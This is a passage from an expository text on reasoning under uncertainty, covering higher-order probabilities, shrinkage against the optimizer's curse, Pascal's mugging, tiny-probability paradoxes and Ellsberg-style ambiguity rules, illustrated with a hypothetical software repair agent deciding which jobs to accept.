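The spread also determines how fast the agent learns. At λ = 1.5, where the threshold is 0.6, one success is enough to justify taking another job with the new method, while the old method would need 25 in a row. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, also from 1987, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) describes a faulty machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails and 2% fair. The first toss has a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the chance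 of heads on the second toss rises to 99%. If the second toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, so the chance returns to 50% and stays there whatever later tosses show.

*Probability knowledge and metaprobability*, an online discussion, illustrates this with a choice between two gambling boxes, one brown and one green. Each has a 0.45 probability of returning $2 for the first coin. Suppose a coin is worth $1, the brown box's probability stays at 0.45, and half of all green boxes pay nine times in ten while the others never pay. The brown box loses 10 cents a coin on average. The green box also loses 10 cents on average on the first coin, but a win proves that the box is one that pays, so the next coin gains 80 cents on average. A player who has two coins for the green box and stops after a loss expects to gain 0.45 × $0.80 − $0.10 = $0.26.

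Some commenters correctly pointed out that the puzzle needs no new kind of probability, because the chance of a second win given a first one already distinguishes the boxes. But a player would need such a number for every possible sequence of wins and losses, and all of them can be calculated from a distribution over θ.

A wide spread also makes further evidence more valuable. At λ = 1, watching one job before deciding on the next is worth 0.167 with the new method and 0.005 with the old. Pearl quotes a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a specialist clinic with a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based on the clinic's usual cases. The specialist may want to ask many questions before deciding on an internal examination. After asking them, she may reasonably go ahead with the examination even if the chance is still 10%, because further questions wouldn't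 change it much.

### What evidence can and cannot reduce

Researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and the rest aleatoric. For a single job with success probability p, the variance of the outcome splits exactly:

p(1 − p) = variance of θ + average of θ(1 − θ)

The agent's expected Brier score of 0.25 splits into 0.083 + 0.167 for the new method and 0.0025 + 0.2475 for the old. Learning the true success rate would remove the first part, lowering the expected score by a third for the new method and by 1% for the old.

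Evidence reduces uncertainty about the success rate θ on average, though a surprising result can increase it. An agent with a Beta(9, 1) distribution over θ assigns success a probability of 0.9, and the standard deviation of θ is 0.09. One failure lowers the probability to 0.82 and raises the standard deviation to 0.11.

Lin and colleagues say that collecting more data generally can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. But which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on how the agent describes the world. Pearl points out that if someone models a coin toss with Newtonian mechanics, almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the coin's starting position and spin. Software is a clearer case, because when the code determines whether a fix works, an agent can in principle reduce its uncertainty about the fix.

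Pearl proposes calling a probability unsure if the event has possible causes that are themselves in doubt and would change the probability a good deal. Effects don't count, since a hidden bell that rings whenever the coin lands heads would settle the outcome without making anyone less sure of the 50%. He doesn't limit the test to evidence the agent can actually get, because if a patient refuses to answer any questions, the specialist can't learn more, yet her 10% is no firmer than before.

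In Pearl's example, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. Across the eight combinations, the chance ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.078. News that the star will play and that rain is likely raises the mean to 0.556 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.063.

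Pearl's definition fits the way people ordinarily talk about being unsure, but it depends on which causes the modeller lists. Obtainable evidence is what matters when deciding whether to investigate, because firmness has no bearing on a question nobody will answer. Lin and colleagues warn that part of a software agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and that a model can't estimate this part by examining itself. To estimate it, the repair agent's owner would have to log how often the test server gives a wrong result.

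### The regress and the replies to it

Leonard Savage admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others. According to Kyburg, Savage thought this feeling was useful only for deciding which probabilities to revise when several of them conflict. Savage also worried that an agent that assigned probabilities to its probabilities would need a third level for its doubts about the second, and so on without end.

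*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) argues that a hierarchy of probabilities about probabilities has to stop somewhere, and that either way of stopping it raises a problem. If it stops at a definite distribution, one can ask why the agent is certain of that distribution when it was uncertain of the probabilities below. If it stops at unquantified doubt, the agent ends up with a range of expected utilities, which it could have had without the extra levels.

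Extra levels cause no mathematical problem. Suppose the agent can't decide between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) for a method and gives each a weight of one-half. The mixture is itself a distribution over θ, and after one success its mean is 0.586. Any number of levels reduces to a single distribution in the same way. But the dilemma does show that the top level can't be used to justify itself, and the choice of top level can change what the agent should do. At λ = 1.5, an agent with this mixture should decline the next job after one success, whereas an agent with Beta(1, 1) should take it.

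Skyrms argued in 1980 that higher-order probabilities are essential to a correct account of belief. He used constraints on people's opinions about their own opinions to derive rules for how beliefs should change. Kyburg answers that a single joint distribution over the hypotheses and the states can replace higher-order probabilities. In his view, a separate second order adds nothing conceptually, though it may save computation. Pearl thinks even the joint distribution needs no special step, because a model of an event's causes already implies how the probability would vary. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) similarly treats higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations within one model.

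Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the lower-level number represents. For a loaded die, θ is a physical frequency and the distribution over θ is a belief, so nobody needs a belief about a belief. The same is true of the repair agent's success rates. Skyrms's claim is about agents that are unsure of their own degrees of belief. A language model may be such an agent, since the confidence it states, its token probabilities and how often its sampled answers agree can all differ.

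Jaynes wanted a distribution that would also cover single claims such as the one about Mars. For a claim A, he introduced the proposition A_p, meaning roughly that the probability of A is p whatever else one has been told. The mean of the distribution over these propositions is the probability of A, and its spread reflects how easily new evidence would move that probability. *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003) explains that he was motivated by the problem of memory, because a robot that stored only isolated facts would have to search everything it had ever learned before tackling each new problem.

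Readers of *The Ap distribution*, an online essay about the idea, pointed out that statisticians already do this and call it hierarchical modelling. That seems correct for coins and repairs, but A_p is harder to interpret for Mars because it is unclear what anyone could learn that would make all other evidence irrelevant.

A distribution over rates can also commit an agent to more than it knows. In Kyburg's *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013), someone with no evidence gives a probability of 0.01 to the first ball from an urn being purple, and 0.02 to the second being purple if the first is. Let θ be the long-run proportion of purple balls. If the order of the balls doesn't matter, the mean of θ is 0.01 and the mean of θ² is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so θ has a variance of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A value above 0.11 is more than ten standard deviations from the mean, so by Chebyshev's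 inequality its probability is at most 1%. The person's two casual guesses therefore imply being at least 99% sure that no more than 11% of the balls are purple. An agent should check what a distribution implies before adopting it, and widen the distribution if it can't accept the implications.

### The reflection principle

Under the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen named in 1984, an agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely it is to hold each. When the repair agent first considered a trial, it expected to reach 0.875 after a pass, which had a probability of 0.72, and 0.25 after a fail, which had a probability of 0.28. The weighted average, 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25, equals its probability at the time, 0.7. An agent that expects to conditionalize satisfies the principle automatically.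 *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) derives the same property from coherence over time without assuming any particular way of changing beliefs.

The principle allows large changes, as long as the agent can't predict their direction on average. Someone with a coin that has either two heads or two tails knows that one toss will move the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0 or 1. But if, over many jobs, the repair agent's probability rises by an average of five points between reading a bug report and finishing the fix, its starting probabilities are too low or its final ones are too high.

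An agent should not defer to future beliefs that would result from a malfunction. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* describes a forecaster with a 1% chance of a brain injury that would make her believe an event is 90% likely. Without the injury, she will believe it is 10% likely. The weighted average of these future beliefs is 10.8%, but she should say 10%, because the injury would not be evidence about the event.

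### Reporting firmness

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) advises forecasters to state a shaky estimate of 0.37 as 0.37 and add how far they expect it to move, for instance by a factor of two after another hour's thought. Rounding it to "roughly 0.4" loses information. A decision-maker can use the 0.37 if she has to choose now, and the expected change helps her judge whether to wait if she doesn't.

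How resilient a probability is depends on the kind of evidence. With Beta(28, 12), the results of ten more timing-fault repairs would typically move the agent's probability of 0.7 by about 3 percentage points. The trial on a copy of the program would typically move it by 28. The agent would mislead the client by calling the estimate "resilient" without saying which evidence it is resilient to.

People round figures partly because precise ones can suggest more expertise than the speaker has. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes research in which stating a figure's uncertainty in numbers made members of the public less confident in the figure but did not reduce their trust in its source.

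Ranges are common and easy to misread. "40% to 60%" might mean that the long-run success rate has a 95% chance of lying in that range, as with Beta(50, 50). It might instead mean that the next result will move the probability to 40% or 60%, as with Beta(2, 2). After three more successes, the probability would be 0.515 under Beta(50, 50) and 0.714 under Beta(2, 2), so at λ = 2 the agent should take the next job only in the second case. The speaker might also mean that the evidence doesn't single out any probability in the range, which calls for different decision rules. Even when the meaning is clear, a decision-maker with a single choice still needs the mean, which may not be the midpoint of the range.

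Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, replaces the range with a base rate and three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The probability to act on is belief plus the base rate times uncertainty. With the usual settings and a base rate of 0.5, the new method gets 0, 0 and 1, and the old one gets 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Both give a probability of 0.5, but the new method has higher uncertainty because fewer results lie behind it.

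For yes-or-no questions, this is a Beta distribution written in another notation, so it has the same strengths and weakness. The uncertainty figure falls with every result the agent counts, even if the results come from jobs quite unlike the next one. If the 98 repairs by the old method were all on small programs, an uncertainty of 0.02 would be far too low for a large one.

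## Correcting for errors in one's own estimates

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate, and takes that estimate at face value, should expect the option to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if none of the agent's estimates is biased, because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to contain an error in the option's favour.

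### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each contains a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.5, so the agent overestimates the option that looks best by about 1.5 on average. With three options the average is 0.85, and with thirty it is 2.0. The more options the agent considers, the more it overestimates the one it ranks highest.

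The same thing happens when the options differ in value:

average of the highest estimate ≥ highest true value ≥ average true value of the chosen option

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for the best option, and that estimate equals the option's true value on average. The second holds because no option is worth more than the best one.

The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, because errors then seldom change which option the agent picks. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects their published figures, which were too low. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When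 they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

The curse can lead the repair agent to take jobs it should decline. Suppose it writes ten candidate fixes, each with a 0.7 chance of working, and estimates each chance with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. At λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. The highest estimate exceeds it about 82% of the time, and each job the agent then takes loses 0.5 on average. With a single candidate, the estimate would exceed the threshold only 16% of the time.

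These estimates are unbiased, because for any given fix they average out to its true chance of working. But they are not calibrated, since only 70% of the fixes estimated at 0.85 work. If each estimate were the right probability given everything the agent knew, including the other nine estimates, the highest one would not be too high on average.

### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent expected before making it. Suppose the true values of similar options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The agent's estimate x differs from the true value v by a normal error with standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given the estimate is proportional to

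exp(−(v − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − v)² / 2e²)

This product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where

(v − m) / s² = (x − v) / e²

Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

v = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (x − m)

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the agent should keep. If the two variances are equal, the share is one-half, so with a prior mean of 0, an estimate of 10 becomes 5. If the error's standard deviation is ten times the prior's, the same estimate becomes about 0.1. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The repair agent did something similar when it added 20 imaginary repairs to its 20 timing faults, which moved its estimate halfway from 60% to 80%.

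Shrinkage removes the curse if the prior is right. If ten options have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation, the highest estimate averages 2.18 above the prior mean, while the true value of that option averages 1.09 above it. Shrinking the estimate halfway toward the prior mean therefore corrects it on average.

When all the estimates are equally rough and have the same prior, shrinkage keeps them in the same order and changes only how the best option compares with choosing none of them. When some are rougher than others, the order can change too. BeerAdvocate gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 in 2011. By that formula, a restaurant with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

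An agent with many estimates can learn part of the prior from them. The variance of the estimates should be about s² + e². If it is no larger than the error variance alone, the options probably differ very little, and the agent should shrink the estimates almost all the way to their average. This method is called hierarchical Bayes. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, both Smith and Winkler's paper and one of his own from the following year use it. With only ten estimates, though, the measured variance is typically off by nearly half. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that if the prior is wrong, the correction no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid disappointment.

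### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used shrinkage to criticize donors who rank charities by rough calculations. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he imagines someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. If she also makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, taking the estimates literally would favour the research. Comparing charities this way also gives them no reason to be open about their work, because a well-supported estimate counts for no more than a guess.

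Karnofsky's most striking result concerns estimates whose error grows with the claim. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let an estimate of X have an error with a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is

X / (X² + 1)

which is 0.5 at X = 1, about 0.1 at X = 10 and 0.001 at X = 1,000. Beyond X = 1, the larger the claim, the less it is worth. Karnofsky doesn't advise donors to calculate this adjustment, since he thinks a formal prior usually leaves out too much. He prefers to rely on judgement and on conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support.

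The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that none of this counts against maximizing expected value, only against calculating it badly. He is right, and Karnofsky's argument is best read as a warning about the calculation. Ord also disputed the shape of the prior, and the adjusted estimate depends heavily on that shape. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described one of the best 5% of charities working on a parasitic disease. A typical one then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of those charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they span only a factor of ten.

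*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that his normally distributed prior almost rules out large values. The prior's density ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10⁻²² of its density at the mean. The reply gives the example of an invention that might be worth 0, 1 or 100, with probabilities of 0.4999, 0.5 and 0.0001. An analysis of the invention gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analysis gives 100, the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. But if the prior probability of 100 had been 0.01, with the probability of 0 reduced to compensate, the same result would have raised the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4.

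An agent can also shrink an estimate too much by counting a prior twice. The repair agent's 0.7 already includes the success rate for all repairs, so an owner who moved it further toward that rate for the same reason would be counting the rate twice.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Shrinkage allows for errors of a known size. An agent may also rely on an argument that contains a mistake nobody has noticed. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg observe that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

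P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw contributes 10⁻⁵ to the total risk, and the possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about 10⁻⁹. The total is therefore about one in a hundred thousand, 10,000 times the report's figure. Doubt of this kind matters much less for moderate probabilities, since it may change 10% only to 10.001%.

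A one in a thousand chance of a flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, used an argument of about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of one danger was at most two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

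Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real gap in the argument for the collider's safety after it had run for five years. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions for so long, but observers exist only where their planet has survived, so nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so even an important flaw in a safety argument need not mean that the danger is high.

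The second term is well founded when the agent has a record of similar arguments. Suppose the repair agent analyzes the code in detail and derives a probability of 0.999 that its fix will work. In its log, 2% of such analyses contained a mistake, and half the fixes based on those mistaken analyses still worked. Its probability should then be 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.989. At λ = 99 the threshold is 0.99, so it should decline the job.

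For a disaster that has never happened, the second term is mostly guesswork. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that we have very little idea how likely a collider disaster would be if the safety arguments failed. In the example, replacing the 1% with one in a million lowers the total from one in a hundred thousand to one in 500 million. An agent can conclude that the report's figure is too confident even without a reliable number to replace it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme case of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in the physics is so much larger that the figure has almost no bearing on the real risk.

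More evidence can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A second argument that shares an assumption with the first reduces the doubt much less.

### Pascal's mugging

If an agent allows for its own error by giving every claim at least a 0.01% chance of being right, however large the claim, anyone can sway it by promising more. Pascal's mugging is an extreme version of this problem, which Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a vast reward in return. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, adds numbers. Pascal values the wallet as much as one day of happy life, and the mugger promises 10¹⁸ such days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger is honest at 10⁻¹⁶, so the offer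 has an expected value of 100 days, a hundred times what the wallet is worth.

This is possible because expected value is probability multiplied by value, and value has no limit. For any probability p above zero, a promise of more than 1/p days has a higher expected value than the wallet. The mugger can therefore ask Pascal for his probability and then name a large enough reward.

One reply is that a strange reward for refusing is just as likely as one for paying. Ord and colleagues say something similar about dropping a pencil, which seems as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. The reply to the mugger works only if the two chances are almost exactly equal. If the mugger's words make the reward for paying even slightly more likely, a large enough promise gives the agent a reason to pay.

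Correcting for estimation error doesn't solve the problem either. In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, but on meeting one he always forms an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰. The mugger then promises 1.5 days divided by that estimate. On average, a mugger's chance of being honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever Pascal's estimate. If he estimates 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is worth 0.75 days, and he should plan to refuse it. If he estimates 10⁻²⁰, the promise is 10,000 times larger and worth about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept offers only from the muggers who seem less honest. Pascal objects that he should ignore his worthless estimate and use a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead. The mugger would then promise 1.5 days divided by that probability, making the offer worth 1.5 days, and Pascal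 should accept it from either kind of mugger. More realistic models change how large the promise has to be, but some promise is always large enough.

### The trilemma for tiny probabilities

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding this result has a drawback. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by 0.1%. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which have left her ticket with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

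Every theory of how to value gambles must therefore have at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness: for any guaranteed payoff and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the guarantee.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

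If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always offer another attractive swap. If it is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, so the theory is reckless. Expected value theory is reckless when value has no upper limit.

**Bounded utility.** One remedy is to cap utility. If nothing is worth more than a trillion wallets, a promise with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being kept is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a wallet. For the devil's offers, suppose x years of life have a utility of x / (x + 1,000), which never reaches 1. The woman should then stop after six swaps, when she has a 99.4% chance of a million years.

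This seems sensible, but the theory is timid. It gives a million years a utility of 0.999001, so no number of further years could justify a 0.1% drop in her chance of getting them. Beckstead and Thomas find such limits especially implausible for bad outcomes, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many have gone before. But limiting only the utility of gains would leave an agent vulnerable to muggers who make threats instead of promises.

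A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect. Suppose an agent applies the same formula to the number of good lives that ever exist, and compares a certain 1,000 new lives with a 50% chance of 3,000. If nobody has lived before, the certain option is better, because it adds 0.5 while the gamble adds an average of 0.375. If 9,000 good lives have already been lived, the gamble is better, because it adds an average of 0.0115 while the certain option adds 0.0091.

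**Priors that fall with the size of the claim.** An agent can instead treat larger promises as less likely to be true. A promise of N days contributes N times its probability to expected value, so if the probability falls faster than 1/N, larger promises count for less. Karnofsky's normal prior has this effect. But the same rule applies to true claims. If the prior probability of being able to save N people were 1/N², an astronomer who found an asteroid threatening eight billion people would start from odds of about 6 × 10¹⁹ to one against being able to save them. Evidence can overcome such odds, but an agent that underestimated the strength of the evidence would ignore a real threat. The prior also doesn't help with the devil's tickets, whose probabilities are set by the offer, so the underlying theory remains reckless.

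**Cutoffs.** A third proposal is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero. A fixed cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ fails in a raffle with a trillion tickets, because each ticket's chance of winning is 10⁻¹² and the agent would ignore every possible winner. The philosopher Nicholas Smith avoids this by letting the cutoff vary between decisions and keeping it no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome.

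A cutoff also protects the agent only late. With a cutoff at 10⁻¹⁰ and no ceiling on utility, the dying woman would accept the devil's first 23,014 swaps, giving up a guaranteed year of life for a chance of about one in ten billion of living longer. After acting almost recklessly up to that point, she would become timid and refuse the next swap however much it offered.

### A cutoff tied to an AI agent's reliability

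In *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint with no experiments, Razdan proposes a less arbitrary cutoff for AI agents. The agent would estimate the probability that its reasoning or perception has failed completely, for example through faulty hardware or corrupted software, and ignore any possibility less likely than that. Razdan suggests a figure of 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that a malfunction would always be a better explanation for any evidence of a less likely possibility, so no amount of evidence could make that possibility worth considering.

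That step is wrong as it stands, because a malfunction doesn't make all evidence equally likely. Before the repair agent opens a log file, it gives a probability of 10⁻¹², well below 10⁻¹⁰, that the file contains any particular random 12-digit code. After reading a code in the file, the agent can be almost certain that the code is there, because a malfunction would hardly ever produce exactly those digits.

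The cutoff is also risky when the unlikely outcome is a disaster. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than a complete failure of the agent's reasoning, and that engineers can study the rarest ones separately with other cutoffs. But a widely used agent might take a trillion actions, each with a 10⁻¹¹ chance of destroying irreplaceable records, and cause about ten disasters by ignoring the risk every time. When a calculated risk is smaller than the chance of a mistake, Ord and colleagues raise the estimate, whereas Razdan's agent would lower it to zero.

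Even so, a cutoff would protect an agent from the crudest offers without changing its utilities. Razdan also suggests that a group of independent agents could use a lower cutoff than any one of them could alone, since a majority would rarely fail together. Copies of one model would gain less from this because they can share a fault.

### Wilkinson's defence of following the expectation

Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion, which they call fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives are worse. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down trades that look clearly good, such as one of the devil's swaps. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability outweigh enormous differences in value. Their choices will depend on events they can't affect, even ones in ancient Egypt. And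 in many cases they must prefer the safe option now, knowing that they would prefer the gamble if they learned some unknown fact, whatever it turned out to be. Wilkinson finds fanaticism "highly plausible" compared with these implications.

These are serious objections to bounded utility and cutoffs, but recklessness has comparable problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent must value any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite one. Another problem arises in the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Her actual winnings are always finite, so a reckless player would always pay to exchange them for another game, and she knows this before she starts.

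An agent that is unsure which theory is right doesn't thereby reach a compromise between them, at least if it weighs the theories by their expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any credence at all in a reckless theory would then make the agent reckless.

An agent that deals with strangers has another reason to avoid recklessness, because anyone can easily make a larger promise or threat. The repair agent's owner could set limits on its utility far beyond the stakes of any real job. These limits would protect the agent from the mugger and leave ordinary choices almost unchanged, because a utility function with distant limits is nearly a straight line over everyday gains and losses.

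## Deciding without a single probability

Every correction so far leaves the agent with one probability to act on, but the evidence may sometimes be too thin to support a single number. The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a choice in which many people act as if they had no single probability.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. A player first chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. She then chooses between a ticket for "red or yellow" and one for "black or yellow". The most common choices are red first and "black or yellow" second.

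No probabilities fit both answers. Preferring the red ticket means that P(red) is greater than P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" means that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) is greater than P(red). The value of $100 makes no difference, because every ticket has the same prize.

These choices break one of the axioms in Savage's theorem. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people don't tend to follow the axioms in such cases and don't wish to. Savage himself broke them when Ellsberg tested him, though the economist Paul Samuelson did not. Ellsberg called these situations ambiguous, meaning the evidence doesn't single out one probability.

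### Four rules for the urn

Let b be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and let $100 have a utility of 1. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The agent holds a set C of probability functions and rates each act by its lowest expected utility:

V(act) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × U(act, s)

The red ticket is worth 1/3 whatever b is. The black ticket is worth b, which could be 0. "Red or yellow" is worth 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3, and "black or yellow" is always worth 2/3. The agent therefore makes both common choices. It would do the same with a much narrower range for b, as long as that range extended to both sides of 1/3.

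Ellsberg's own rule is milder. It takes a weighted average of an act's expected utility under the agent's best estimate and its worst-case expected utility, giving the estimate more weight the more the agent trusts it. If the best estimate is one-third for each colour, this rule also produces the common choices unless the agent trusts the estimate completely.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth model in 2005. The agent gives each possible probability function a weight wᵢ, works out the act's expected utility under each, and averages the results after applying a function φ:

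V(act) = Σ wᵢ × φ(EUᵢ(act))

If φ is a straight line, this rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it rises ever more slowly, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility depends on which probability function is right. Suppose the urn is equally likely to have no black balls or no yellow ones, and φ is the square root. The black ticket then scores ½ × √0 + ½ × √(2/3) = 0.41, the same as a guaranteed utility of 0.17, while the red ticket scores √(1/3) = 0.58, the same as a guaranteed 0.33. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the rule approaches maxmin.

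Philippe Smets separated the level at which an agent believes from the level at which it bets. At the first level, the agent distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. Here "red" gets 1/3 and "black or yellow" gets 2/3, with nothing assigned to black or yellow alone. The agent's belief in black, the mass that implies black, is 0. Its plausibility, the mass compatible with black, is 2/3. When the agent has to bet, it divides each mass equally among the possibilities in its set:

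betting probability of x = Σ m(A) / (number of possibilities in A), over all sets A that contain x

This gives one-third to each colour.

| Ticket pays on | Expected utility | Maxmin | Smooth model (as a certain utility) | Smets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | b | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

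Smets's agent is indifferent in both choices, so his theory doesn't justify the common answers. The theory differs from ordinary probability in how it handles new evidence. Suppose someone looks at the ball and truthfully says that it isn't yellow. The whole 2/3 on "black or yellow" moves to black, so the agent now bets on black with probability 2/3. Under ordinary probability, an agent that began with 1/3 for each colour would move to 1/2. The 2/3 is correct only if the urn has no yellow balls, and the agent hasn't been told that.

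### Why an agent might use a set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports that statisticians and psychologists, among others, use models of this kind. One reason is that spreading probability evenly gives different results depending on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose the repair agent knows only that a fault lies in the code, the disk or the memory. If it treats the three causes as equally likely, the code gets a probability of 1/3. If it groups them into software and hardware and treats those as equally likely, the code gets 1/2. With a set of probabilities from 1/3 to 1/2, the agent doesn't have to choose between two equally arbitrary answers.

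The agent's Beta distributions for its success rates also need a starting point. Even the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), commits the agent to a 10% probability that the success rate is below 0.1. An agent with no evidence may have no better reason for 10% than for 2% or 30%.

The other reason is protection against a wrong model. Suppose the agent's best estimate of the probability that a fix will work is 0.85, but it can't rule out anything from 0.6 to 0.9. At λ = 4, an agent acting on 0.85 takes the job and expects to gain 0.25. If the true probability is 0.6, it loses 1 on average, so a maxmin agent declines. An act's true expected utility is at least its maxmin value as long as the true probability is in the set. But if the true probability is 0.9, the agent that declines gives up an expected gain of 0.5.

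### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that such caution can be irrational. Suppose an agent's probabilities for a claim H run from 0.1 to 0.8, and it knows that it will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets gains 5 for certain. At probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is −5 at p = 0.8. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is −7.5 at p = 0.1. A maxmin agent that looks at each bet separately therefore refuses both and gains nothing.

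No agent with a single probability would do this, because A is worth taking whenever p is below 0.6 and B whenever p is above 0.4. Such an agent would pass up the certain 5 only for something it values more. At p = 0.7, for instance, it takes B alone, which has an expected value of 7.5. Elga (2010) concludes in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

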